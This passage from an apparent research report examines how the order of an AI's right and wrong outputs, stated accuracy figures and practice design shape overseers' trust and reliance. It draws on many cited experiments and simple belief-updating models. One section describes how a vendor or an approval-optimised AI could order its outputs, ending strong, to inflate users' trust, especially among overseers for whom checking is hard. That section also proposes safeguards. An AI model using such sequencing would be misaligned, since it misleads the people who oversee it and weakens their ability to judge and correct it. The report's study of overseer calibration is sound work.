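| Right, right, wrong | 76%, 72% | 11%, 11% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 58%, 54% | 7%, 21% |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 65%, 62% | 6%, 6% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 33%, 29% | 13%, 14% |

Acceptance depended on the quality of the current advice. In the final session, between 53% and 93% of people who saw correct advice accepted it, compared with between 6% and 21% of those who saw wrong advice. The group whose only good session came first had higher average trust than the group whose only good session came last, but it accepted far fewer suggestions at the end, which was sensible because those suggestions were wrong. First impressions probably had little effect because people could quickly compare a home with the client's list.

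Only two comparisons in the table isolate the effect of order, by matching both the number of sessions with right advice and the kind of final session. People who had right, wrong and then right advice accepted more of the final suggestions than those who had wrong, right and then right advice. This fits a lasting first impression, but the groups were small, with 14 people in one and 17 or 18 in the other. In the other comparison, between right-wrong-wrong and wrong-right-wrong, hardly anyone in either group accepted the final suggestions.

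The last row shows a different danger. In that group, 54% of people asked for the AI's suggestion in the first search, but only 29% did in the last. If the AI had improved after that, most of them would not have found out.

### When the latest error costs the most

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found the opposite pattern. In their experiment, 364 people checked an AI's labels on 14 images, playing either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting teenagers on social media. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Any mistake came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between, and people learned the right answer after every image. An earlier group of volunteers had sorted the mistakes into severe and mild. Participants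 rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

| Average trust | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

(The groups without an error were assigned to a severity level but never saw a mistake.)

Trust was lowest when a severe error came on the last image. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency, and add that a late error leaves the AI no chance to regain trust. Mild errors had little effect on trust wherever they came.

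The important comparison for a designer is between a severe error at the start and one at the end. The researchers don't list it among their significant contrasts, which compare the late severe error in the military role with mild errors or none. The gap between early and late severe errors is 0.26 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported averages and spreads give a p-value of roughly 0.06 before any correction for multiple tests. A recency effect is therefore plausible for severe errors, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

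Studies of robots conflict on whether early or late failures do more harm. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (2024), report that a failure at the end of a robot's task disproportionately lowers people's opinion of it. Freel and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 experiment by Alessandra Rossi and others, set in a simulated emergency, in which severe errors did more harm at the start than at the end. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues' summary, Munjal Desai and others found in 2013 that early unreliability in a robot affected trust more than later unreliability.

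Trust and reliance can also respond differently to the same error. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors and also recovered. In Mesters's *When the AI is wrong*, people estimated the share of orange pixels in an image with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 10% of trials. The 197 people in the analysis rated the AI as more trustworthy when the error came early than when it came late, but both groups moved their estimates towards its advice by similar amounts. Mesters suspects that many people may not have noticed the errors.

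### Sorting out the conflict

When people rated their trust goes a long way towards explaining which errors appeared to do more damage.

| Experiment | When people rated their trust | Error that cost more trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues (insects, experts only) | After every five images | Early |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues (homes) | After each of three sessions, then averaged | Early, if only one session was good |
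| Kahr and colleagues (legal cases) | Repeatedly during the task | Early |
| Freel and colleagues (images) | Once, at the end | Late, if severe |
| Mesters (pixels) | Once, by questionnaire | Late |

An example shows how one person could produce both results while reacting to errors in the same way. Suppose a reviewer rates her trust in a model after each of 14 drafts, one of which contains an error. Her trust starts at 7 out of 10. The error cuts it to 3, and each correct draft after that restores one point until it is back at 7. If the error comes first, her ratings average 6.3 and end at 7. If it comes last, they average 6.7 and end at 3. A researcher who averaged her ratings would conclude that early errors do more damage, while one who asked her only at the end would conclude that late errors do.

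Reliance can reasonably fall further after an early error than after a late one, because people have seen less evidence in the AI's favour. By the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule, an error on the third draft, after two correct ones, lowers the estimate of a model's reliability from 75% to 60%. An error on the twelfth, after eleven correct ones, lowers it only from 92% to 86%. After 14 drafts with a single error, the estimate is 88% whichever draft contained the error. The larger fall in reliance that Kahr and colleagues saw after early errors could therefore be reasonable. It would be an order effect only if it remained after everyone had seen the same cases.

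Timing doesn't explain everything, and two results look like real primacy effects. The students in the first kitchen experiment underrated the tool's strengths at the end of the task, just after using them. The entomologists' final estimates of the classifier's accuracy depended on which labels they had seen first.

One possible reason is that people who lose confidence in a system stop paying attention to it. The kitchen students could settle a question by watching the videos themselves, and those who started with the weaknesses used the explanations less. Freel and colleagues' participants had to look at every label and then learned whether it was right, so a bad start couldn't keep them from seeing the AI's later successes. In an earlier experiment than the one above, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people could switch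 between levels of robot autonomy, and drops in reliability changed how often and when they switched. An early drop can then have lasting effects because the person takes over and sees less of what the robot can do.

How people use an algorithm seems to matter in other settings too. *When Algorithms Err*, by Antino Kim, Mochen Yang and Jingjing Zhang, reports two experiments in which the effect of a substantial error depended on when it occurred and how people used the algorithm in making the decision. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary of this work, early errors lowered reliance, while late ones lowered it only temporarily. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title summarises Kim's research on the timing of errors, adds that people were more willing to rely on an AI when they could adjust how much they depended on it.

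Onboarding combines both situations. During practice, the designer can make trainees look at every case, as the image-labelling experiment did. Their rating of the model at the end will probably depend heavily on the last few cases. Once real work begins, a reviewer who has lost faith in the model may start writing her own decisions without reading its drafts, so her bad impression can persist. A reviewer who trusts the model too much stops opening files, as in the opening example, and never discovers her mistakes.

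Even two measures of opinion can disagree. *Judging Robot Ability* (2024) distinguishes people's stated impressions of a robot from those measured indirectly. After a strong first impression, people gave too much weight to signs of competence in their stated opinions, but the indirect measure showed no such bias. Someone relying on a questionnaire alone might therefore conclude that a trainee has recovered from a bad start when her quicker reactions still reflect it.

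#### Language models

Newer work with generative AI offers little evidence about order so far. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust fell at once, then recovered much more slowly than participants' ratings of each answer's reliability. Confidence scores, explanations of what the model could do, and user control all led to about the same rate of recovery. The researchers conclude that early errors may do irrevocable damage, but every participant saw the error on the same question, so the experiment can't show that a later error would have done less.

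Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), showed 577 people AI-generated diagrams, varying the error rate (10%, 30% or 50%) and the difficulty of the tasks. More errors reduced use of the AI. Like the Berlin comparison between people who had and had not seen an early wrong diagnosis, this is evidence about which cases to include. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), had 234 people debug an AI system to learn to judge it critically. The exercise reduced reliance without making it more appropriate. The researchers suggest that meeting the system's weaknesses early may explain this, but they did not test a version that introduced the weaknesses later.

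### Which order to use

No order described here has been shown to help people accept right outputs and catch wrong ones in later work, which is the result that matters for onboarding. The evidence on each order is uneven.

| Order | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths first | Yes, in blocks | More errors during the task in both kitchen experiments, with better estimates of the system's strengths in the first only |
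| Weaknesses first | Yes, in blocks | Fewer errors during the task, but in the first kitchen experiment people underrated the strengths, and experts in the insect experiment kept their distrust |
| Failures spread among successes | Barely | Freel and colleagues placed a single error at random and measured only trust |
| Mostly strengths at first, with occasional explained failures | No | Nourani and colleagues proposed it after the first kitchen experiment |
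| Right and wrong outputs side by side | No | Nourani and colleagues proposed showing both kinds at the start, after the insect experiment |

The kitchen researchers suggest that a designer could start with the system's weaknesses to limit mistakes, or with its strengths to help people understand what it can do, depending on which matters more. That trade-off now looks doubtful, because the larger experiment found no overall effect of order on people's understanding of the system. Mistakes in an insurer's practice session also don't harm real claimants, so limiting them there is worth little unless the caution carries over into real work.

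Spreading the failures out seems the best default, though the argument for it rests more on reasoning than on results. It protects against both primacy and recency effects. If the four failures come first in the set of twenty cases, a trainee who remembers mainly the first five cases will recall an error rate of 80%, and one who remembers mainly the last five will recall no errors. With one failure in each group of five, both will recall the whole set's error rate of 20%.

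A random shuffle doesn't guarantee that failures are spread through the sequence. It leaves the first five cases without a failure 28% of the time, and the last five equally often. The designer should put one failure in each group of five and vary its position within the group, so that trainees don't learn to expect a failure on every fifth case.

Blocks also teach a habit that has no use at work. Partway through a run of failures, a trainee can do well by rejecting every draft, and in a run of successes by accepting every draft, so she never has to tell a good draft from a bad one. Mixing successes and failures forces her to judge each draft.

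Contrasting pairs could also show the trainee what to look for. The designer might place two whiplash claims next to each other, one that the model drafted correctly and one that it got wrong because it overlooked an earlier injury. The relevant difference is easier to spot when the two claims are together than when they are fifteen cases apart. The wrong draft should come first in some pairs and second in others, or the trainee may learn its position instead. Mozannar and colleagues used contrasting examples within their lessons but did not compare this with showing the same examples apart, so we don't know how much the pairing contributed.

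Pairing failures with successes and spacing the pairs out can conflict when there are few failures. With four failures and sixteen successes, the designer can pair each failure with a success from the same region and still spread the pairs through the sequence. If the designer has only one failure from a region, it should probably come after one or two successes from that region. A trainee who sees the failure first has nothing to compare it with, and the entomologists' comments suggest that an expert may distrust the system for some time because of it.

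### Using order to inflate trust

If the order of cases can change what people think of a system, someone who profits from their trust can exploit that. If the company selling the insurer its model also supplies the onboarding, it could put the worst drafts first, end with ten flawless ones, and then ask trainees how much they trust the model. The company would not have hidden or lied about anything, and the insurer might take the high ratings as proof that the training had worked.

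Freel and colleagues worry that AI systems in general could give weak answers early and finish with a strong one, leaving users with more confidence than the systems' records justify. They add that nobody would have to intend this, because a system trained to maximise engagement or approval could learn to end conversations with a strong answer. They present these as hypotheses, since they did not test a manipulative sequence.

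Their results suggest that manipulation by ordering has limits. Trust after a severe error on the first image averaged 2.98, compared with 3.40 for people who saw no error, so thirteen correct labels in a row did not fully restore trust. Moving the severe error from last place to first raised trust by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and moving a mild one did not raise it. In the house-hunting experiment, people who could easily check a suggestion mostly rejected bad ones regardless of how the earlier sessions had gone. Manipulation by ordering is likely to work best on overseers who find checking slow or difficult, as many overseers of capable AI systems do.

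The safeguards that Freel and colleagues propose are meant mainly for systems in use:

- Outputs should carry timestamps and appear in chronological order by default, and audits should flag artificial reordering.
- Closing summaries should reflect the whole interaction, including earlier errors.
- Tamper-proof logs should record errors, corrections and the occasions on which users overrode the system.
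- Auditors should examine what a system is optimised for, especially if trust or compliance is part of the goal.

They also want regulators to consider how a system presents its outputs as well as the field in which people use it. The EU's AI Act assigns risk mainly by field, so regulators could overlook a persuasive sequence in a supposedly low-risk product.

An onboarding sequence can't follow the rule about chronological order, because the designer selects past cases and has to arrange them. Even with a random order, some trainees will see the model perform better early on than others will. But the designer can make the arrangement open to inspection. The insurer could require the vendor to hand over the full list of cases and explain their order, or have its own staff arrange them. At the end, trainees could see a tally of all practice cases by region, including the early failures, beside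 the model's real error rates.

The insurer should also not treat higher trust ratings as evidence that an order works, since trainees who trust a model more tend to accept more of its drafts, both right and wrong. Similarly, if a safety team ends every session on a frightening failure and its trainees reject more wrong drafts only because they reject more drafts of every kind, the order has made them more suspicious but no better at telling wrong drafts from right ones.

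## Predicting how long an order effect lasts

An order effect does an insurer little harm if it fades within a week of real work, but it could do a lot if it lasts for months. None of the order experiments described so far followed people for more than a few days. But simple models of how people learn from each case predict how quickly two trainees who saw the same cases in different orders will agree again.

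The order of drafts cannot affect the final estimate of a trainee who only counts how many were right and wrong. Suppose she starts out believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen seven correct drafts and three wrong ones (a Beta(7, 3) prior), and then adds each new draft to her count. After eight correct drafts and two wrong ones, her estimate is (7 + 8)/(10 + 10) = 0.75, whatever order they came in. This is the earlier (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule with a different starting point, and it also assumes that the AI's reliability does not change.

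Another trainee keeps no count. She has only a current level of trust, T, and after each draft she moves it part of the way towards the result:

T ← T + a(x − T)

Here x is 1 for a correct draft and 0 for a wrong one, and a is her learning rate. Suppose a is 0.1 after a correct draft and 0.3 after a wrong one, because failures affect her more. A correct draft then closes a tenth of the distance between T and 1, and a wrong draft removes three-tenths of T. Starting from 0.70, her trust changes as follows:

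| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong drafts first | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Two wrong drafts last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The same ten drafts leave her at 0.72 in one order and 0.43 in the other. This recency effect comes from forgetting, because every update shrinks the influence of all the earlier drafts. The extra weight on failures makes the effect larger but doesn't cause it. With a rate of 0.1 for both successes and failures, she would still end at 0.81 in one order and 0.71 in the other. A trainee who counted drafts but gave each wrong one triple weight would end at 15/(15 + 9) = 0.625 in both orders.

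Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, found this kind of forgetting in a task without AI. People saw eight coloured beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box and estimated after each bead which of two boxes it was. Order should not have mattered, because the box never changed during a round and the drawn beads stayed on the screen, but people ended up more confident when most of the supporting beads came late. The researchers explain this with a rule that shrinks the old belief (in log-odds) before adding the new evidence. If each step keeps 88% of the old belief, the first of eight beads counts only 41% as much as the last. The researchers suggest that such discounting may be a sensible response to an imprecise memory of one's earlier belief. Some participants instead gave their old beliefs too much weight, which would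 make early evidence count more.

The T rule also predicts how long the difference lasts. Suppose both trainees now review the same claims and learn the right answer each time. Each update multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a, so a correct draft shrinks it by a tenth and a wrong one by three-tenths. The gap of 0.29 halves after about seven correct drafts and falls below 0.05 after 17. A higher learning rate therefore makes the order effect larger but shorter.

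### Hogarth and Einhorn's conditions

The T rule is a special case of the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their model, a person adjusts her current belief S, between 0 and 1, for each new piece of evidence. Negative evidence lowers S by α × S × the strength of the evidence, and positive evidence raises it by β × (1 − S) × the strength. With a strength of 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the model gives exactly the numbers in the table. The stronger a belief is, the more negative evidence lowers it and the less positive evidence raises it, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

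Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on how people form their judgement as well as on the evidence:

| Situation | Predicted effect of order |
|---|---|
| Mixed evidence, with a judgement after each item | Recency |
| Mixed evidence, simple and short, with one judgement at the end | Primacy |
| Mixed evidence, complex, with one judgement at the end | Recency, because people can't hold it all in mind and update as they go |
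| A long series | A push towards primacy, as people become less sensitive to new items |
| A short series in which all the evidence points the same way | None |

The model predicts primacy when someone judges only at the end, because they may anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the others together. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a test of some of these predictions. Mixed evidence produced recency, which was stronger when the items differed more in value. Training designed to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect, so explaining order effects to trainees may not remove order effects either.

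The model is harder to apply to onboarding. Freel's participants gave a single rating at the end, yet severe errors appeared to produce recency. This fits the model if participants were updating their opinions after each image without reporting them, which is plausible because they received constant feedback. But a designer would have to know that in advance to predict the result. In a series of twenty practice cases, feedback after each case would encourage recency while the length of the series would encourage primacy, and the model does not predict which effect would be stronger.

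### What makes early cases last

One route to primacy is a learning rate that falls with experience, but it must fall faster than the rate of the trainee with the Beta(7, 3) prior. She moves her estimate 1/11 of the distance to the first result, 1/12 of the distance to the second, and so on. At this pace, the smaller steps exactly offset the forgetting, so all the drafts count equally. Suppose instead that a trainee's rate is 0.2 for the first two drafts, while she is making up her mind, and 0.02 afterwards. Starting from 0.70, she ends at 0.53 if the two wrong drafts come first and at 0.80 if they come last.

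Early cases can also change how a trainee interprets later ones. After two bad drafts, she may attribute a good one to luck or an easy claim. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, a study of people's beliefs about themselves, gave participants a balanced mixture of positive and negative feedback. Even after twenty pieces of feedback, those who had received more of the positive feedback early had shifted their beliefs further in a positive direction. The evidence on judgements of cause and effect is less consistent. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* cites some earlier experiments that found primacy, some that found recency and others that found no effect of order.

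Order effects probably last longest when people stop gathering evidence. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they never collect the evidence that would correct a bad first impression. Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

Adding this to the T rule can reverse its prediction. Suppose the trainee stops reading the AI's drafts whenever her trust falls below 0.4. If the two failures come first, her trust falls to 0.34, she stops reading, and it stays there. If they come last, her trust ends at 0.43 and she keeps reading, and another 20 correct drafts bring it to 0.93. The rule produced a recency effect when she had to read every draft, but now it produces a primacy effect that doesn't end on its own. This could be easy to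 fix. If her supervisor asks her to read one more draft and it is correct, her trust rises to 0.41 and she starts reading again, at least until the next failure.

In a gambling task, people who kept playing partly recovered from a bad start. Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, had people earn points by pumping up virtual balloons, which they lost if a balloon burst. Someone who stops pumping early never learns how large the balloon could have become. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the first five or ten of 30 balloons were unusually lucky or unlucky. People adjusted once their luck changed, but the early experience still influenced them, and ten such balloons did not have a reliably more lasting effect than five. In a second experiment, people who had started with bad luck averaged 7.1 pumps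 over 30 later, unbiased balloons, compared with 8.1 after good luck and 7.9 after a neutral start. This partial recovery may not extend to a trainee who ignores the AI's drafts, because the unlucky group kept playing.

Denrell and March's account fits excessive distrust better than excessive trust. In the situations they describe, people see the results of the options they choose, so they eventually discover when an option is bad. An overseer who has stopped opening files gets no such correction, so her good first impression can last as long as a bad one.

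### How well fitted models predict people

The rates of 0.1 and 0.3 look plausible compared with the results in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Seventy-five people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the person's own answers, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

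Failures therefore moved trust about three times as far as successes, but the estimated learning rates were similar. Average trust at the end was between 57 and 82, so people had further to fall than to rise. At a trust level of 70, a fall of 4.3 points is about 6% of the distance to 0, and a rise of 1.6 points is about 5% of the distance to 100. This gives rough learning rates of 0.06 after a failure and 0.05 after a success.

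Their final ratings allow a check on this estimate. If the AI is right with probability r, average trust under the T rule settles where gains and losses balance:

T = r × a₁ / [r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀]

where a₁ is the rate after a success and a₀ the rate after a failure.

| Aid's reliability | Average trust after 40 trials | Predicted with rates of 0.05 and 0.06 | Predicted with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 |
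|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 66 | 44 |
| 80% | 74 | 77 | 57 |
| 90% | 82 | 88 | 75 |

The lower, more equal rates fit better, though not perfectly. They also predict a much smaller order effect, 0.04 instead of 0.29. Starting from 0.70, a trainee with these rates ends at 0.75 if the two failures come first and 0.71 if they come last.

A single pair of rates won't fit every task. With trust at 0.80, it would take about five successes to make up for a failure at the lower rates and eight at the higher ones, while the Berlin researchers estimated that it would take about 20 with their spacecraft aid. The effect of a failure also varies within a task. Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept it. A practice failure that misleads a trainee will probably lower her trust more than one she catches,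 even at the same point in the sequence.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) tested a counting model much like the Beta(7, 3) example. Each success adds one amount to a person's tally, each failure adds another that is usually larger, and both amounts vary from person to person. The data came from 39 people who steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and one more rating every ten trials after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

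This is good accuracy, but we can learn little from it about the effect of order. The counting model predicts that order has no effect on final trust, and Guo and Yang did not compare people who saw the same results in different orders. They also did not compare their model with simply guessing that trust stays at its last reported level, which could do well when a new rating arrives every ten trials. Some people didn't fit the model at all. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did.

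Their results do suggest when to ask for ratings. Extending the initial ratings from ten trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. Asking for ratings every two trials instead of every ten during the main task reduced it to 0.059. For an insurer, a few ratings after trainees start work may be more useful than many extra ratings during onboarding.

#### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

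Many AI systems also report how confident they are, so trainees have to learn how well that confidence predicts accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. The colours were equally common, so people could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was informative, too high, too low, or reversed, meaning that high confidence usually accompanied a wrong answer.

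People learned to correct for overconfidence well. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, which was about the same final level as with informative confidence or underconfidence. With reversed confidence, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group were still at or below 60% over the last 20 trials. These people began by treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right. By the end, they had mostly stopped using it but had not learned to treat it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

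Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a version of the T rule that has two moving parts, baseline trust b and sensitivity to confidence w. If the AI reports confidence c, the person's estimate v that it is right is given by

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)].

After feedback, both b and w change in proportion to the error in the person's estimate. With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a person estimates an 89% chance that an answer the AI gives with 90% confidence is right. If that answer is wrong, then at the rates fitted to the overconfidence group, her estimate for the next answer with 90% confidence falls to 82%. Her estimate for an answer with 50% confidence also falls, from 65% to 55%.

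The fitted rates are a reason not to treat a stronger reaction to wrong answers as a fixed trait. With an overconfident AI, baseline trust moved faster after wrong answers (0.46, compared with 0.29 after right ones). With an underconfident AI, it moved faster after right answers (0.51, compared with 0.14 after wrong ones). The model matched 75% of people's choices, where guessing would match 50%. This accuracy is high enough to describe how a group learns, but too low to predict which drafts a particular reviewer will accept. Li and Steyvers did not vary the order of cases either.

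### What a designer has to measure

If trainees must look at every case and their learning rates stay constant, the models predict that the last cases will count most and that the order effect will shrink at a known rate. If trainees can stop looking, early failures may have lasting effects. To use these predictions, the designer needs the trainees' learning rates and a record of which cases they look at.

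A quick way to estimate the rates is to ask trainees how their trust would change. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people how accurate they would think the AI was after one correct answer, and after one wrong one. A trainee who starts at 70% and answers 73% and 49% has a rate of 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 for correct answers and 0.21/0.70 = 0.3 for wrong ones. But only 440 of the 720 sets of answers gave estimates the researchers could use in their main analysis. People's actual estimates also seldom changed, and were more likely to change after a surprising result, so a trainee's trust may change in occasional jumps instead of the smooth steps in the table.

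A more direct test is to give two groups of trainees the same practice cases in different orders, then give both groups the same further cases with feedback. The gap between the groups' trust ratings at the end of practice shows the size of the order effect, and the gap's decline over the further cases shows how long the effect lasts. In Yang's experiment, trust ratings for the 80% reliable aid had a standard deviation of 17 points after the last trial. With that much variation, an insurer would need nearly 300 trainees per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap, but only about half a dozen per group for a 29-point gap. Most insurers could therefore detect only large order effects. The test should also record which files trainees open, since groups that differ in their trust ratings may not differ in their checking.

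All these forecasts are measured in cases with feedback, not days at work. If the reviewer learns the right answer on one claim in ten, she has to review about 170 claims to get feedback on the 17 correct drafts needed to shrink the larger gap below 0.05. If she gets no feedback and draws no conclusions from its absence, the gap does not shrink.

She may instead count every draft that nobody complains about as correct. Under the T rule with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, 20 such drafts would move one trainee from 0.72 at the end of practice to 0.97, and the other from 0.43 to 0.93. The order effect would have almost disappeared, but if the drafts were for injury claims, both trainees would trust the AI far too much, because it is right on 70% of them.

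## Instructions, practice and feedback around the cases

Two trainees who see the same twenty cases in the same order can still develop different habits if only one of them was told beforehand that the model is 95% accurate, or was shown the right answer after each case.

### What a stated accuracy does

The simplest thing to tell a trainee is how often the model is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how such a figure affects reliance. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each dater, they made their own prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases.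 Each figure was true of one of four models, but all four made identical predictions about these 40 daters. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy on the first 20 daters and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before this feedback, people who had heard 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the others when they disagreed with the model. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback (eta squared = 0.061) and 1.4% after it.

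One tally of 20 predictions removed about three-quarters of the effect, though 20 predictions are weak evidence. A model that is right on 90% of cases will score 80% or lower on 20 of them about 13% of the time, and one that is right on 70% will score 80% or higher about 24% of the time. The stated accuracies came from 500 cases. For the 90% model, adding a score of 80% on the 20 new cases gives 466 right out of 520, which is still just under 90%. Giving the tally more weight makes sense only if the earlier cases differed from the new ones, which is reasonable to suspect with real AI systems.

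Two further experiments varied the model's score in the first half. When it got only 55% right, hearing at the start that its accuracy was 60% rather than 90% no longer made much difference, although a wider gap, between 50% and 90%, still did. When everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, people who had seen a higher score in the first half switched more often, whatever accuracy they had initially heard.

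People also seem to have compared the model's score with their own. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or beat the model in the first half. After the feedback, every group agreed with the model more often, including people who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. A lower score than expected can therefore raise reliance if the trainee's own score is worse.

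Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not whether they followed it on the right cases. A single accuracy figure can't help people much in choosing those cases, so an insurer should state the accuracy for each region.

A description of a system can make people agree with the system more, even if it contains no such figure. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, told people that the AI in a simulated job-interview trainer was either basic or advanced. People who read the advanced description said they agreed more with its outputs and were more willing to use them. An insurer should probably delete words like "state-of-the-art" from a vendor's training slides.

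### Preparing people for an imperfect system

Stating a system's accuracy may have less effect when the figure is much lower than people expect. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and was right only half the time, while people typically expected about 75%. They tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge that showed the 50% figure, four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections.

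In a study that analyzed data from 116 people, those who saw the gauge rated the assistant's expected accuracy at 6.8 on average, on a scale where 10 meant always correct. Those who didn't see it gave an average rating of 7.9. A rating that matched the gauge would have been 5, so seeing the gauge closed less than half of the gap.

A second study analyzed data from 325 people, who each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten emails. One missed eight meeting requests and wrongly highlighted two sentences, while the other missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight sentences. Afterwards, people rated the version with more false highlights 7.1 for accuracy and the version with more misses 5.8. The researchers suggest that misses annoyed people more because a false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas people have to add a missed request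 to the calendar by hand. People had no tally of the assistant's results, and after 20 emails they still overestimated its accuracy.

Preparation made people more accepting of the version with more misses (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.6 without preparation) but not of the other version. Acceptance meant finding the assistant helpful and being willing to use and recommend it. Preparation did not significantly affect how accurately people handled the emails.

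For a consumer product, greater user acceptance may be enough. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a guide for designers of AI products, suggests that people who know a prediction could be wrong may trust it less but use the product more in the long term. But an insurer wants its reviewers to catch wrong drafts, and a reviewer who expects errors may be less bothered by them without catching more of them.

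*When to Explain?* (2024) similarly tested the timing of explanations, with 303 people. Explanations given before use seemed most valuable when the AI's performance was biased, while those given afterwards seemed most valuable when it was not. People given both tended to feel that their trust was better calibrated, but the study did not measure their reliance.

#### What experts ask to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted an introduction to the assistant's general strengths and limits, and to what its developers had designed it to do, more than they wanted the reasons for any one prediction.

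Knowing what a model was designed to do can matter as much as knowing how accurate it is. Suppose the insurer trained its model to reproduce past settlements. A reviewer who assumes it applies the policy's wording will misunderstand why it disagrees with her, and may defer to it on the claims that the company used to settle wrongly.

Writing the introduction can also expose problems in the product. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues describe how preparing training materials for a prostate-cancer assistant changed the development team's understanding of what its users needed. For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaborative*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to improve such introductions. Interviews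 are good for finding what an instruction sheet lacks, but they can't show that adding it would change which outputs people accept.

### The practice cycle

After the instructions come the cases. A full practice cycle has four steps: the trainee judges the case alone, sees the AI's output, makes a final decision, and learns the right answer. The lesson depends on who was right:

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | What she can learn |
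|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both can handle this kind of case |
| Right | Wrong | She can catch this error, if she kept her answer |
| Wrong | Right | The AI can correct her here, if she let it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement with the AI does not make an answer safe |

Without the first step, she can't tell the second row from the fourth. If she accepts a wrong draft, she won't know whether the draft led her to abandon the right answer or she would have made the same mistake alone. In the first case she should trust her own judgement more, and in the second she needs to open the file.

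Seeing the AI's output lets the overseer compare it with her own answer, and if the two disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong. Making a final decision lets her practice the choice she will face at work. If she only watched the model succeed and fail, she could learn where it fails and still not act on the lesson, like many of the people who wrote accurate lessons in Mozannar's first experiment.

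When people can't check a model's output against the right answer, they look for another way to judge it. In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*).

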